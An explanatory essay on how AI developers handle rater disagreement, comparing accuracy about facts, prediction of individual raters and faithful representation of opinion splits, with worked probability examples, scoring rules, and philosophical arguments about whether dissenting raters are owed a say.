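# When accurate prediction and faithful representation of human disagreement call for different AI designs

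## What a system can be asked to get right when people disagree

Developers of AI systems pay people, usually called raters or annotators, to judge whether a comment is insulting, whether a photograph shows a cat, or which of two chatbot replies is better. They use the answers to train or test models. Raters often disagree, and not only through carelessness. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that even experts keep disagreeing about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

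The traditional remedy for disagreement is to keep one answer per item, usually the majority's, and drop the rest. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that many researchers now want to preserve the disagreement. Some expect this to produce better systems, while others think people who are outvoted deserve to be heard. Any such reason has to be weighed against what the system is for, and the goal of being "accurate" is ambiguous.

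Suppose ten raters answer the same yes/no question, and seven say yes and three say no. A developer might want any of three things from these votes. Accuracy about the world is how often the system's answer matches a fact that does not depend on what the raters think. Accuracy about people is how well the system predicts the answer a given person or group would give. Disagreement fidelity is how closely the system's outputs match the spread of answers in a stated population. The same ten votes lead to different numbers depending on which one the developer wants.

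### When the question has a factual answer

When people vote on whether a mole in a photograph is malignant, and a biopsy will settle the question, their votes are evidence about the mole. The classic treatment of such votes is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent, and concludes that the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*).

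A developer with the votes already in hand needs the reverse calculation, from the votes to the fact. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives it from Bayes's theorem. Let r be the probability of "yes" before anyone votes, p the chance that each rater is right, and m the margin between the two camps. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{r\,p^m}{r\,p^m + (1-r)(1-p)^m}$$

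If both answers are equally likely beforehand and each rater is independently right 70% of the time, every yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 and every no vote divides them by the same amount. Three of the yes votes cancel against the three noes. Four remain, so the odds are (0.7/0.3)⁴, about 29.6 to 1, and the probability of "yes" is 96.7%. (The 70% in this calculation is the raters' reliability. That seven out of ten also happens to be 70% plays no part in it.)

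List stresses that only the margin in votes matters. A 52 to 48 split in a panel of a hundred is exactly as strong evidence for the majority's answer as the split in the panel of ten, while a 70 to 30 split among a hundred raters would give odds of more than 500 trillion to 1 in the majority's favor.

The last figure, 97%, isn't believable because of the assumptions behind it. If "yes" had only a 10% chance before the vote, the original seven-to-three result raises it to 77%. If "yes" starts at 50% but the raters are right 60% of the time, the same result gives 84%. Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* shows that when the raters' competence is unknown, the size of the panel matters as well as the margin. Independence is the most fragile assumption. If six of the seven yes voters copied the seventh, the independent evidence is one yes against three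 noes, and the formula gives an 84% chance that the answer is "no".

### When the question is one of taste

If the question is instead whether a joke is funny, the formula still produces 96.7% from the same votes, but that figure is no longer the probability of anything, because there is no fact for the seven to be right about. The finding is that about 70% of people like these raters think the joke is funny and about 30% do not.

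The 70% figure is an estimate. If the ten raters are a random sample from a larger population, a standard 95% interval for the share who would say yes runs from roughly 40% to 89%. With a thousand raters and the same split, the interval would narrow to within three points either side of 70%. More raters would thus make the estimate for the joke more precise without moving it from 70%. For the mole, the probability of "yes" would approach 100% if the split stayed at 70/30 as more independent raters were added.

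Plenty of questions mix the two cases, and the votes alone cannot settle which calculation applies; separating mistakes from legitimate differences takes further evidence.

### Predicting one more rater

A system can still try to predict what the next person will say about the joke. Suppose 70% of the population would say "yes" and 30% "no", and the system has to guess the answer of someone picked at random. If it always says "yes", it matches 70% of the time. If it randomly says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, it matches 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Psychologists call the second strategy probability matching, and *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* uses the same calculation to show why it looks irrational in a person choosing between two buttons that pay out at different rates.

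So on this measure, a system that represents disagreement faithfully predicts people's answers less accurately, by twelve percentage points. But this conflict arises because the system must give a single answer, and the result changes if it can state a probability instead. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. For a forecast q of "yes", the average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so at q = 0.7. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is also smallest there.

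| Forecast of "yes" | Likelier answer matches | Average logarithmic penalty | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (tie, so a coin toss) | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.765 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | infinite | 0.30 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting her honest belief. The logarithmic and Brier scores are strictly proper. Counting matches, which statisticians call the zero–one score, is proper but not strictly so, because other forecasts can do as well as the honest one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that this score depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. This is why every figure in the column is 70%.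 A developer who counts matches therefore has no reason to prefer a model that has learned the split over one that has learned to ignore the dissenters.

The two strictly proper scores can also rank forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four forecasts of solar flares, and one of them comes third on the Brier score but last on the logarithmic score, with an infinite average penalty. They also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat giving zero probability to something that then happens as "an unforgivable sin". For disagreement the severity may be welcome, since a forecast of 100% "yes" gives zero probability to the three dissenters' answers. Both scores are in everyday use. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the forecasting site Good Judgement Open as using the Brier score and its rival Metaculus as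 using the logarithmic score.

Even with a strictly proper score, somebody must still choose the ground truth, the answer against which the developer scores the system. In the mole case, the best forecast of the biopsy is 96.7%, while the best forecast of the next rater's answer is still 70%, if seven in ten such raters say yes. Using either forecast in place of the other raises the average penalty on the logarithmic score. A 70% forecast of the biopsy has an average penalty of 0.38, when 0.14 was possible, and a 96.7% forecast of the next rater's answer has one of 1.05, when 0.61 was possible.

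Something like the match-counting problem occurs in real data. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition, LeWiDi-2025, with two tasks. In Task A, teams predicted the spread of answers to each item. In Task B, they predicted each named rater's answer. One dataset held 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, which 506 raters had marked as ironic or not. On Task A, most teams beat a baseline that predicted the same spread for every item. On Task B, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%. The organisers suspect that the large number of raters made Task B hard. The arithmetic above suggests that the scoring may also have mattered, because the most common label was already right about 68% of the time, which left little room for knowledge of who dissents to improve a match-counting score.

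Results from the same competition also suggest that the two aims can support each other. The three best teams overall on Task A predicted individual raters' responses, then combined those predictions into a distribution.

### What the model learns and what it gives out

Developers make a similar choice earlier, when they turn votes into training data. A majority label keeps only the most common answer. For the ten raters that is "yes", and it would also be "yes" if they had split 6 to 4 or agreed unanimously. A soft label keeps the proportions, 0.7 and 0.3, as the training target. Cross-entropy, the standard training objective, is the same as the average logarithmic penalty, so a model does best on a soft label by reproducing the raters' split, and on a majority label by giving "yes" a probability of 1.

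Singh and colleagues tested soft labels by training small classifiers on top of large, fixed pretrained models and varying only the labels. They used three datasets: sentence inference with 100 raters per item, politeness with about seven, and hard-to-classify images with 50. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference data and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The distance between the model's predictions and the spread of raters' answers fell on all three. Their abstract reports an average fall of 32%, but the falls calculated from their tables are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

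They add that on a 60–40 split, a model that confidently gives the majority label may be more accurate than one that reproduces the split, yet represent the raters worse. But it is more accurate only if the other model answers by sampling. If both models report their more likely answer, they are equally accurate.

Language models usually answer by sampling, and the sampling temperature controls how far the output concentrates on the most probable answer. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A model that has learned that raters split 70/30 between "yes" and "no" outputs "yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 84% at 0.5 and always at 0. The chance that its answer matches a random rater's rises from 58% to 64% to 70%. At temperature 2 it outputs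 "yes" only 60% of the time, and higher temperatures bring that figure closer to 50%.

Changing a model's temperature can only sharpen or flatten the distribution it has learned. If the model has learned a 40/60 split between two answers, no temperature will turn that into 70/30, because the order of the answers never changes. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) argues that people disagree because they perceive and interpret things differently, whereas temperature only changes how concentrated a model's output is. *Sample What You Say* (2026) measured this limitation in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a distance from the target distribution where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The best single temperature left a distance of 0.514, and choosing the best temperature separately for each target, with the target already known, still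 left 0.478. In open-ended writing, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) found that higher temperatures widened the range of responses but pushed some of them outside the range that people produced.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A chatbot can also respond to disagreement in ways that a classifier cannot, such as by describing it. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic, by which they mean able to represent diverse human values and perspectives.

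A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. It would explain why some people laugh at the joke and others don't, without necessarily saying how many. A model with steerable pluralism can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a religious tradition or an age group. A model with distributional pluralism gives answers in the same proportions as a target population, so over many conversations it says "funny" 70% of the time. Distributional pluralism is disagreement fidelity applied to a model's own answers, and it suits simulated surveys better than customer support, where an operator wants consistent behaviour. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to have all three properties at once.

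Each has a weakness. A distributional model needs a population to match, and it isn't obvious whose opinions a general chatbot should reflect. It would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. A steerable model may reduce a group to a stereotype. Overton pluralism's weakness is its definition of "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. By the second test, a response could include the three "no" answers about the mole, although "no" has a 3.3% chance of being true. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the risk of false balance and suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer. But for the mole, "no" has 30% support and 3.3% certainty, so a reader needs to know which figure the model is reporting.

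In arguing for pluralism, they list its technical benefits separately from the idea that it is a value in itself. Disagreement has instrumental value if preserving it brings about something else, here more accurate systems, and intrinsic value if it is worth preserving for its own sake.

### The choices a developer has to make

Either kind of value can affect a system only through four decisions its builders make: whom to ask, what to train on, how to score, and what to output.

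For a factual question, the choice of raters depends mostly on their skill. If two independent raters are each right 90% of the time and they agree, the odds that they are right are 81 to 1, which is better than the whole panel of ten gives. For a question of taste, two raters' answers reveal almost nothing about a population, however skilled the raters are, so the panel needs to resemble the people it represents. The training data can be majority labels, soft labels or each rater's answers, identified by rater. Scoring requires both a ground truth and a rule for measuring distance from it.

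The output is the easiest of the four to change later. If a model has learned a 70/30 split, its developer can have it answer "yes" every time, sample its answers or report the split, and can switch between these without retraining it. A developer who trained only on the majority answer, "yes", and discarded the individual votes cannot recover the three noes.

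## Two reasons for keeping disagreement: better answers, or what people are owed

A developer might regret losing the three noes for two different reasons. The noes may have contained information that would have made the system more accurate, or the three people who gave them may have had a right to be counted, whether or not counting them improved the system.

### Four ways disagreement can improve a system

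In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) defend disagreement as a source of knowledge. They object to "perspectival homogenization", their term for when a step in building a system shuts out or weakens relevant disagreement. Majority voting, recruiting a narrow set of raters, and publishing a dataset without the individual votes can all do this. Fazelpour and Fleisher focus on epistemic reasons (those to do with knowledge) because they think AI researchers underrate them, especially for tasks with objective answers. They don't deny that there are also moral and political reasons.

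Fazelpour and Fleisher's simplest argument for diversity is that people with different backgrounds know different things. If raters are checking a medical chatbot's conversations, a nurse and a patient with a chronic illness will each notice errors that the other misses. Their mistakes are also less likely to coincide, which matters because Condorcet's theorem depends on independent errors. Diversity can also change how people work together. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which members of socially similar groups assumed that everyone knew what they knew, shared less information and kept quiet about their doubts, while members of mixed groups expected disagreement and prepared for it. Varied backgrounds help a lot with complex or uncertain work but little with routine work. They improve how people work together only if people talk to one another and everyone in the organization feels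 free to speak.

Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, claims more specifically that people in marginalised groups can come to understand some subjects better than anyone else, particularly how others mistreat them. A Black woman in the US may see the phrase "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype where other raters see a compliment. Standpoint theorists hold that people gain this understanding by thinking critically about oppression together and resisting it, not just by belonging to the group, and that outsiders who join in that work can gain it too. A developer who only recruits more raters from a demographic group may therefore gain little, and wrongly believe that the problem is solved. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations.

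Majority voting is especially wasteful when a few raters know much more than the others. Suppose eight raters who are each right 60% of the time answer "yes", and two who are each right 95% of the time answer "no". If all ten judge independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the eight yes votes favor "yes" by about 26 to 1 and the two no votes favor "no" by 361 to 1. Together, the votes favor "no" by about 14 to 1, but the majority label is "yes". However, the developer has to know which two raters are more reliable to weight the votes this way.

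Disagreement can also bring out evidence through argument. If one rater calls a reply dangerous and another calls it harmless, each expects the other to give reasons. Each looks for evidence for her own view and for flaws in the other's. This bias toward one's own view usually makes individuals reason badly, but it can help the group. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite work showing that groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

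All this requires raters to exchange reasons, but in a typical labelling project they work alone and submit only a label. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the system's output. Nobody asks her why she objected, so she looks like an outlier. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking raters to justify their labels and, because argument takes time and causes friction, choosing carefully who sees whose answers.

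Their remaining argument is that disagreement is a reason to be less confident. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a judgement is rather than about the question itself. The seven-to-three vote on the mole favored "malignant" by about 30 to 1, but a unanimous vote by the same raters would have favored it by almost 4,800 to 1, and a majority label hides that difference. A developer who sees many split votes should also wonder whether her raters are right 70% of the time, and trust a model trained on their labels a little less. This requires that the raters be reasonably well informed and that someone record the disagreement and pass it on.

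Of the four arguments, the one about confidence most clearly supports keeping the votes of people who worked alone. Fazelpour and Fleisher insist that a better way to aggregate isolated judgements can't recover the benefits of discussion, so a soft label provides only some of the benefits they hope for from disagreement. They also don't want developers to preserve every minority view, since some disagreement isn't productive.

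However, they also call the integrity of the development process "valuable in its own right", and say that stating assumptions openly and exposing them to criticism has epistemic value regardless of how the system turns out. This gives scrutiny a kind of intrinsic value, but that value isn't yet something a developer owes to the people who disagree.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Political philosophers have had a similar debate about why democracy is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry separates instrumental defences from intrinsic ones. Condorcet's theorem is the best-known attempt to show that democracies tend to get things right. The political theorist Hélène Landemore also argues that democracies can be expected to decide better than experts because they draw on many ways of thinking.

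Landemore relies on Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which found that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers. The University of Michigan's press release for the work, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, explained that by diversity Hong and Page meant differences in how people represent and approach problems, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age. This distinction matters when applying the result to a panel of raters. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that different concepts of diversity come with different reasons for valuing it, and that ignoring this can lead to unjustified conclusions.

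Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran Hong and Page's simulation, which represents a problem as a loop of 2,000 points. Each point has a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points are better answers. Each problem solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, tries them in turn, and moves whenever a step leads to a higher point. It stops when none of them does. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped, until no member can find a higher point. Over 1,000 random landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine solvers that did best individually. The random team did better 97.6% of the time.

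A team of the best individuals does worse than a random team because its members are too alike. On one of the landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best solvers used steps 4 and 12, and the team used only five of the twelve possible steps. A random team of nine would use about eleven, so there are far fewer places where all its members get stuck.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails to find the best answer, that at any answer other than the best at least one solver will move to another, and that one solver is better than all the rest. In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that these assumptions aren't enough to prove the theorem, because a solver might move to a different answer of equal value. Her counterexample has four possible answers, worth 1, 2,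 2 and 3. Once the best of the three solvers gets stuck on an answer worth 2, the other two can only move the team back and forth between the two answers worth 2, so they don't improve the result.

Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson's deeper objection is that the repaired version is trivial. It allows unlimited copies of each solver and assumes that extra copies add nothing. She illustrates this with six distinct solvers, chosen by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who by assumption can always find the best answer together. If 10,000 throws produce a larger pool, its best fifty members will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random team therefore wins, but real employers don't hire from pools of identical copies. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams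 chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explains the result.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) replied that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though her discussion of randomness has value. Grim and colleagues also side with Hong and Page about the simulation, and point out that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

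But Grim and colleagues don't think the simulation shows much about experts. On a random landscape, the height of one point is unrelated to the height of its neighbours, and success on one landscape doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are more lucky than skilled. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby answers had similar values, ability began to carry over from one problem to another, and teams of the best performers usually beat diverse ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude from their own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes earlier research suggesting that diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability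 more for hard technical problems.

The simulation also differs from data labeling in a more basic way. Its solvers share a single scale for judging solutions, and each can tell when a teammate has found a better one. Raters who disagree about a joke have no such scale, and if they work alone they can't build on each other's answers. The simulation may give some support to putting people with different skills together on a hard problem, such as searching a model for security flaws, but it gives hardly any to keeping dissenting labels in a dataset.

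### From noise to signal to an end in itself

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should stop valuing disagreement only as a way to improve performance. They focus on human label variation, which is disagreement between raters that reflects legitimate differences rather than mistakes. They describe three stages in how researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, have thought about it.

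Before the 1990s, those researchers mostly built specialized tools for organizations. They relied on experts for the correct answers and treated disagreement as noise. Later they turned to everyday language, such as hate speech and fake news, and hired large crowds of raters, who disagreed more. Some researchers came to see the disagreement as a signal that could improve a model. Now that people ask chatbots all kinds of questions, Xu and colleagues argue for a third stage, in which developers treat variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*).

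Xu and colleagues begin their case with the data developers use to train chatbots, in which raters choose between two replies. Often neither reply is objectively better. In one of their examples, a user asks for five blue cocktails. One rater prefers the reply that goes straight to the recipes, and another prefers the one with a friendly introduction. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement. Fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error, so more than a fifth of all examples contained a legitimate difference of opinion. Yet the major public datasets either use a single rater for each example or merge several raters' choices into one.

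A model trained on such data can present one group's preferences to a very large audience as though everyone shared them. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that language models can influence users' decisions and political beliefs, and they want evaluations to cover social effects such as polarization and loss of trust. They recommend that developers recruit raters the way a good survey recruits respondents, with a stated target population and quotas for underrepresented groups. They also want developers to publish each rater's answers, and to collect scores and written comments as well as choices between two replies.

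These are good reasons to keep label variation, but they don't show that it has value for its own sake. Xu and colleagues assert that value more than they argue for it. Their history describes how researchers' attitudes have changed, which doesn't show that the next step is justified. Their concerns about polarization and political influence are about consequences. Even their explanations of *Selbstzweck* sound instrumental. They describe it as "a guiding design principle" for human-centred AI and, in summarizing the three stages, give its purpose as "to align diverse human values". A developer who keeps variation in order to align a system with people's values is using it as a means.

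One could read this more charitably as a case for a firm rule. People often adopt a rule for its benefits and then follow it without weighing them each time. If developers weigh minority answers against cost and performance in each new project, the minority may lose nearly every time, and a firm rule might be the only protection that works. Xu and colleagues accept that preserving variation takes more money and computation, but still want it to be a first-order consideration. However, this would be an instrumental argument for acting as if variation had intrinsic value.

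Xu and colleagues come closest to an argument about what people are owed when they call label variation an "embodiment" of human pluralism. This suggests that the labels matter because of the people who gave them. Xu and colleagues would need some political philosophy to show what a developer owes those people.

### What Rawls and Christiano could add

John Rawls gave the best-known account of why lasting disagreement needn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that thoughtful people living in freedom will go on holding different moral, religious and philosophical views, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. He attributed it to the "burdens of judgment", which include the complexity of evidence and the way people's different lives lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. Rawls concluded that a political society should be governed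 by principles on which its citizens' different outlooks overlap. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasonable citizens should propose only principles that other reasonable people could accept, even if that means leaving out part of the truth as they see it.

Xu and colleagues could use this argument against a developer who trains a chatbot to give only the majority's view on a contested moral question, because the developer is treating a verdict as settled when the minority can reasonably reject it. The argument wouldn't protect every dissenting label. The burdens of judgment explain disagreement between people who have reasoned competently, and a rater who misread the instructions hasn't done so. The argument is about how people who disagree should treat one another, and it doesn't imply that a society should want more disagreement.

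Rawls's argument also doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. He was writing about the principles of a state, which can force its citizens to obey, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's opinions can usually stop using it. His argument applies better to systems that people can't avoid, such as one that a government uses to assess benefit claims.

Thomas Christiano doubts that Rawls's approach works even for the state. A citizen who holds back the principles she cares about most, because others reasonably reject them, has to live in a society that fails by her own standards. It isn't clear why she has lost less control over that society than someone who must live under principles he rejects. If either loss of control is a problem, only complete consensus would solve it, and a diverse society won't reach one. A chatbot that says only what every reasonable user can accept has a similar defect,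 since it fails any user who thinks it leaves out the truth.

Christiano's own defence of democracy rests on what he calls public equality. He argues that everyone's interests matter equally, but that people are fallible and biased in judging interests, including their own. Each person also has a fundamental interest in being able to see that others are treating her as an equal. A wise ruler who weighed everyone's interests correctly in private would not satisfy that interest, because his subjects couldn't know that he had done so. When people disagree about how to run the society they share, Christiano concludes, the only plausible way to publicly treat them all as equals is to give each of them an equal say in the decision.

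Xu and colleagues need this kind of argument because it gives a reason to consult people that doesn't depend on getting better answers. Developers are also fallible and biased about other people's interests. And people can't see that their views have counted equally if they can't find out who rated the model's answers. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that after 2022 the developers of major models almost completely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training.

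It is less clear that Christiano's argument favors soft labels. Many theorists think that treating people as equals requires majority rule, because any other rule favors one option over another. If everyone a system affects had one vote on how it should answer, the majority label would be a fair result, and the losing side would have had their say. They would have a complaint only if the developer had left them off the panel. One problem for this reply, raised in the encyclopedia entry, is that some groups may lose every vote. If speakers of a dialect were outvoted on every comment written in that dialect, it would be hard to persuade them that the process treats them as equals, even though they had an equal vote each time.

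A fair procedure isn't sufficient, either. David Estlund, another theorist of democracy, asks why people shouldn't settle political questions with a coin flip if fairness is all that matters. He therefore requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, as well as to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. A language model that samples from an accurate 70/30 split is running a similar lottery, since each answer is as likely as if the model had picked a rater at random and repeated her view. This is fair to the raters, but it's a bad way to decide whether a patient needs surgery.

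Richard Arneson goes further and denies that people have any claim to a say in decisions apart from the results of giving them one. In his view, only the protection of people's rights or interests can justify giving others power over them, so what matters is how good the decisions are. If a filter wrongly deletes someone's harmless post, she can complain about the mistake. But Arneson's argument implies that she couldn't complain about a correct decision merely because nobody had consulted her.

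Even someone who rejects Arneson's view may doubt that current methods give people a real say. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that recent efforts to align AI with many people's values can fall short of democratic legitimacy. A company that consults thousands of people may still decide on its own which questions to ask, whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

### If a system were just as accurate without asking anyone

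Suppose a company builds a system without consulting a panel, and the system is exactly as accurate as one trained on a diverse panel. What each view implies about this system depends partly on the question it answers.

If the question is whether a mole is malignant, the company might train its system on photographs and biopsy results. As long as the system also gives a confidence estimate, someone who values disagreement only as a means to accuracy has no reason to bring the raters back. Those who think people have a right to a say should also accept this, since that right doesn't plausibly extend to what is in a tissue sample.

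If the question is whether a joke is funny, the company's system would have to predict the 70/30 split without asking anyone in the population. The instrumentalist can reasonably ask how the company knows its prediction is right. To check, the company would need fresh answers from real people, including the kind who tend to dissent, and it would need to repeat the check as tastes changed. It should also make sure that an average doesn't hide large errors about a small group. The company would therefore still consult some people, but to test the system instead of training it. Once the system had passed, the instrumentalist would have to accept that nobody had lost anything by not being asked. Fazelpour and Fleisher could still object if the company refused to explain and defend its assumptions, since they value that openness whatever the outcome.

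People who believe disagreement has intrinsic value would have to decide exactly what they value. If it is the variety of answers a system gives, the company has already supplied it. One of the measures Xu and colleagues propose, "pluralism fidelity", is the same as disagreement fidelity, and a system could get a perfect score on it even if its developers had consulted none of the people it represents.

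If what matters is that people have an equal say, an accurate prediction can't replace asking them. If a government cancelled an election because a polling company could predict the result to the last vote, the party that would have won would still take office. But nobody would have voted, and citizens would have only the government's word that their views counted. A follower of Christiano would say that the government had wronged them. She would have to say something similar about a company that used AI to predict people's views instead of asking them, at least if the system made decisions that people couldn't escape. She would then have to want the company to pay for a consultation even if it didn't change a single answer.

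## Sorting mistakes from legitimate differences before choosing a target

Both reasons for keeping disagreement allow developers to discard some of it. A rater who clicks the wrong button adds no information, and she wouldn't feel silenced if someone corrected the mistake. Some researchers therefore think that accuracy and faithful representation conflict mainly because developers treat all disagreement alike. On this third view, a developer should find out why raters disagreed, correct the mistakes, keep the legitimate differences, and only then choose a training target. Xu and colleagues accept this division, saying that rater training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can often reduce errors, whereas genuine ambiguity and subjectivity "cannot and should not be eliminated".

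### Why raters disagree, and what to do about it

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They separate the sources of bad labels because each calls for a different fix. The simplest source is carelessness, as when a tired rater skips an instruction or judges a text's mood from a few keywords. The team can retrain her, give her feedback or drop her labels.

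None of that helps when the instructions are unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", where raters must mark Berlin as a location or an organization. If the guidelines don't cover cities that stand for governments, careful raters will disagree, and replacing them won't help. One extra line in the guidelines would fix the problem. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who often treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the task itself was probably at fault.

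Sometimes an item lacks the information raters need to label it. Whether a comment containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and a rater who sees only the text has to guess. The developer can supply the missing context or remove the item. If the information no longer exists, the developer can note that in the label. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends labeling an irreducibly ambiguous field in a scanned document with a set of possible readings or an explicit "illegible". Evaluators can then check whether a system declines to answer when it should.

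Other items are complete but have two meanings, such as "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that models for natural language inference should represent both readings instead of picking one.

The remaining disagreements come from differences in values and feelings, which a study cited in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found to be the main source of disagreement about offensive language. Xu and colleagues want to keep this variation, but Harvey and colleagues list better instructions and revised categories as the potential solutions. If a developer tells raters to mark every comment that contains a word from a list, most of the disagreement will disappear, because she is no longer asking what they find offensive. That may suit a company that enforces a written policy, but a company that wants to know whom a comment would upset can't learn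 it from those labels. So even after classifying a disagreement correctly, a developer has to decide what the labels are for before choosing a remedy.

### Asking raters for their reasons

A split vote alone doesn't show why raters disagreed. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that the usual shortcut is circular, because researchers infer that a task is subjective from the raters' disagreement and then use that subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

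One way to tell mistakes from legitimate differences is to ask the same rater again later. A rater who changes her answer was probably careless or torn the first time, while a repeated answer was probably more than a slip, although it could still reflect a misunderstanding. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research mention such a check, and that researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before asking again.

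Raters can also classify their own disagreements, as they did for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments. They had initially given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted one another's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because raters had interpreted the comment differently.

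The most careful attempt is VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, built from 500 inference items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Four raters, all with training in computational linguistics, went through two rounds:

1. Each rater chose one or more labels for an item (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither) and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations.
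2. At least a month later, each rater saw all the pairs for every item without names, including her own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the raters who gave it still endorsed their own explanations in the second round. In one item, a rater labelled a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia and gave an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand", though neither sentence mentions a speaker. In the second round, everyone rejected the explanation, including the person who wrote it.

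By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. Removing the explanations for those labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing labels that other people reject leaves labels that people agree on. But some disagreement remained after both filters. The average item had 1.76 labels at first, 1.50 after raters checked their own explanations, and 1.28 after their peers checked them.

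The procedure is slow, taking each rater about 41 hours over the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes of combined labor per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors, using a measure on which random guessing scores 14.7. GPT-4 scored 31.3 when given the explanations. Counting how many of 100 earlier crowdworkers had chosen each label scored 32.5, and counting the peers' approvals scored 46.5. A label's unpopularity is therefore some evidence that it is a mistake, but approval from a few peers who have read the explanations is a better guide than the choices of 100 crowdworkers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to both write and validate the explanations.

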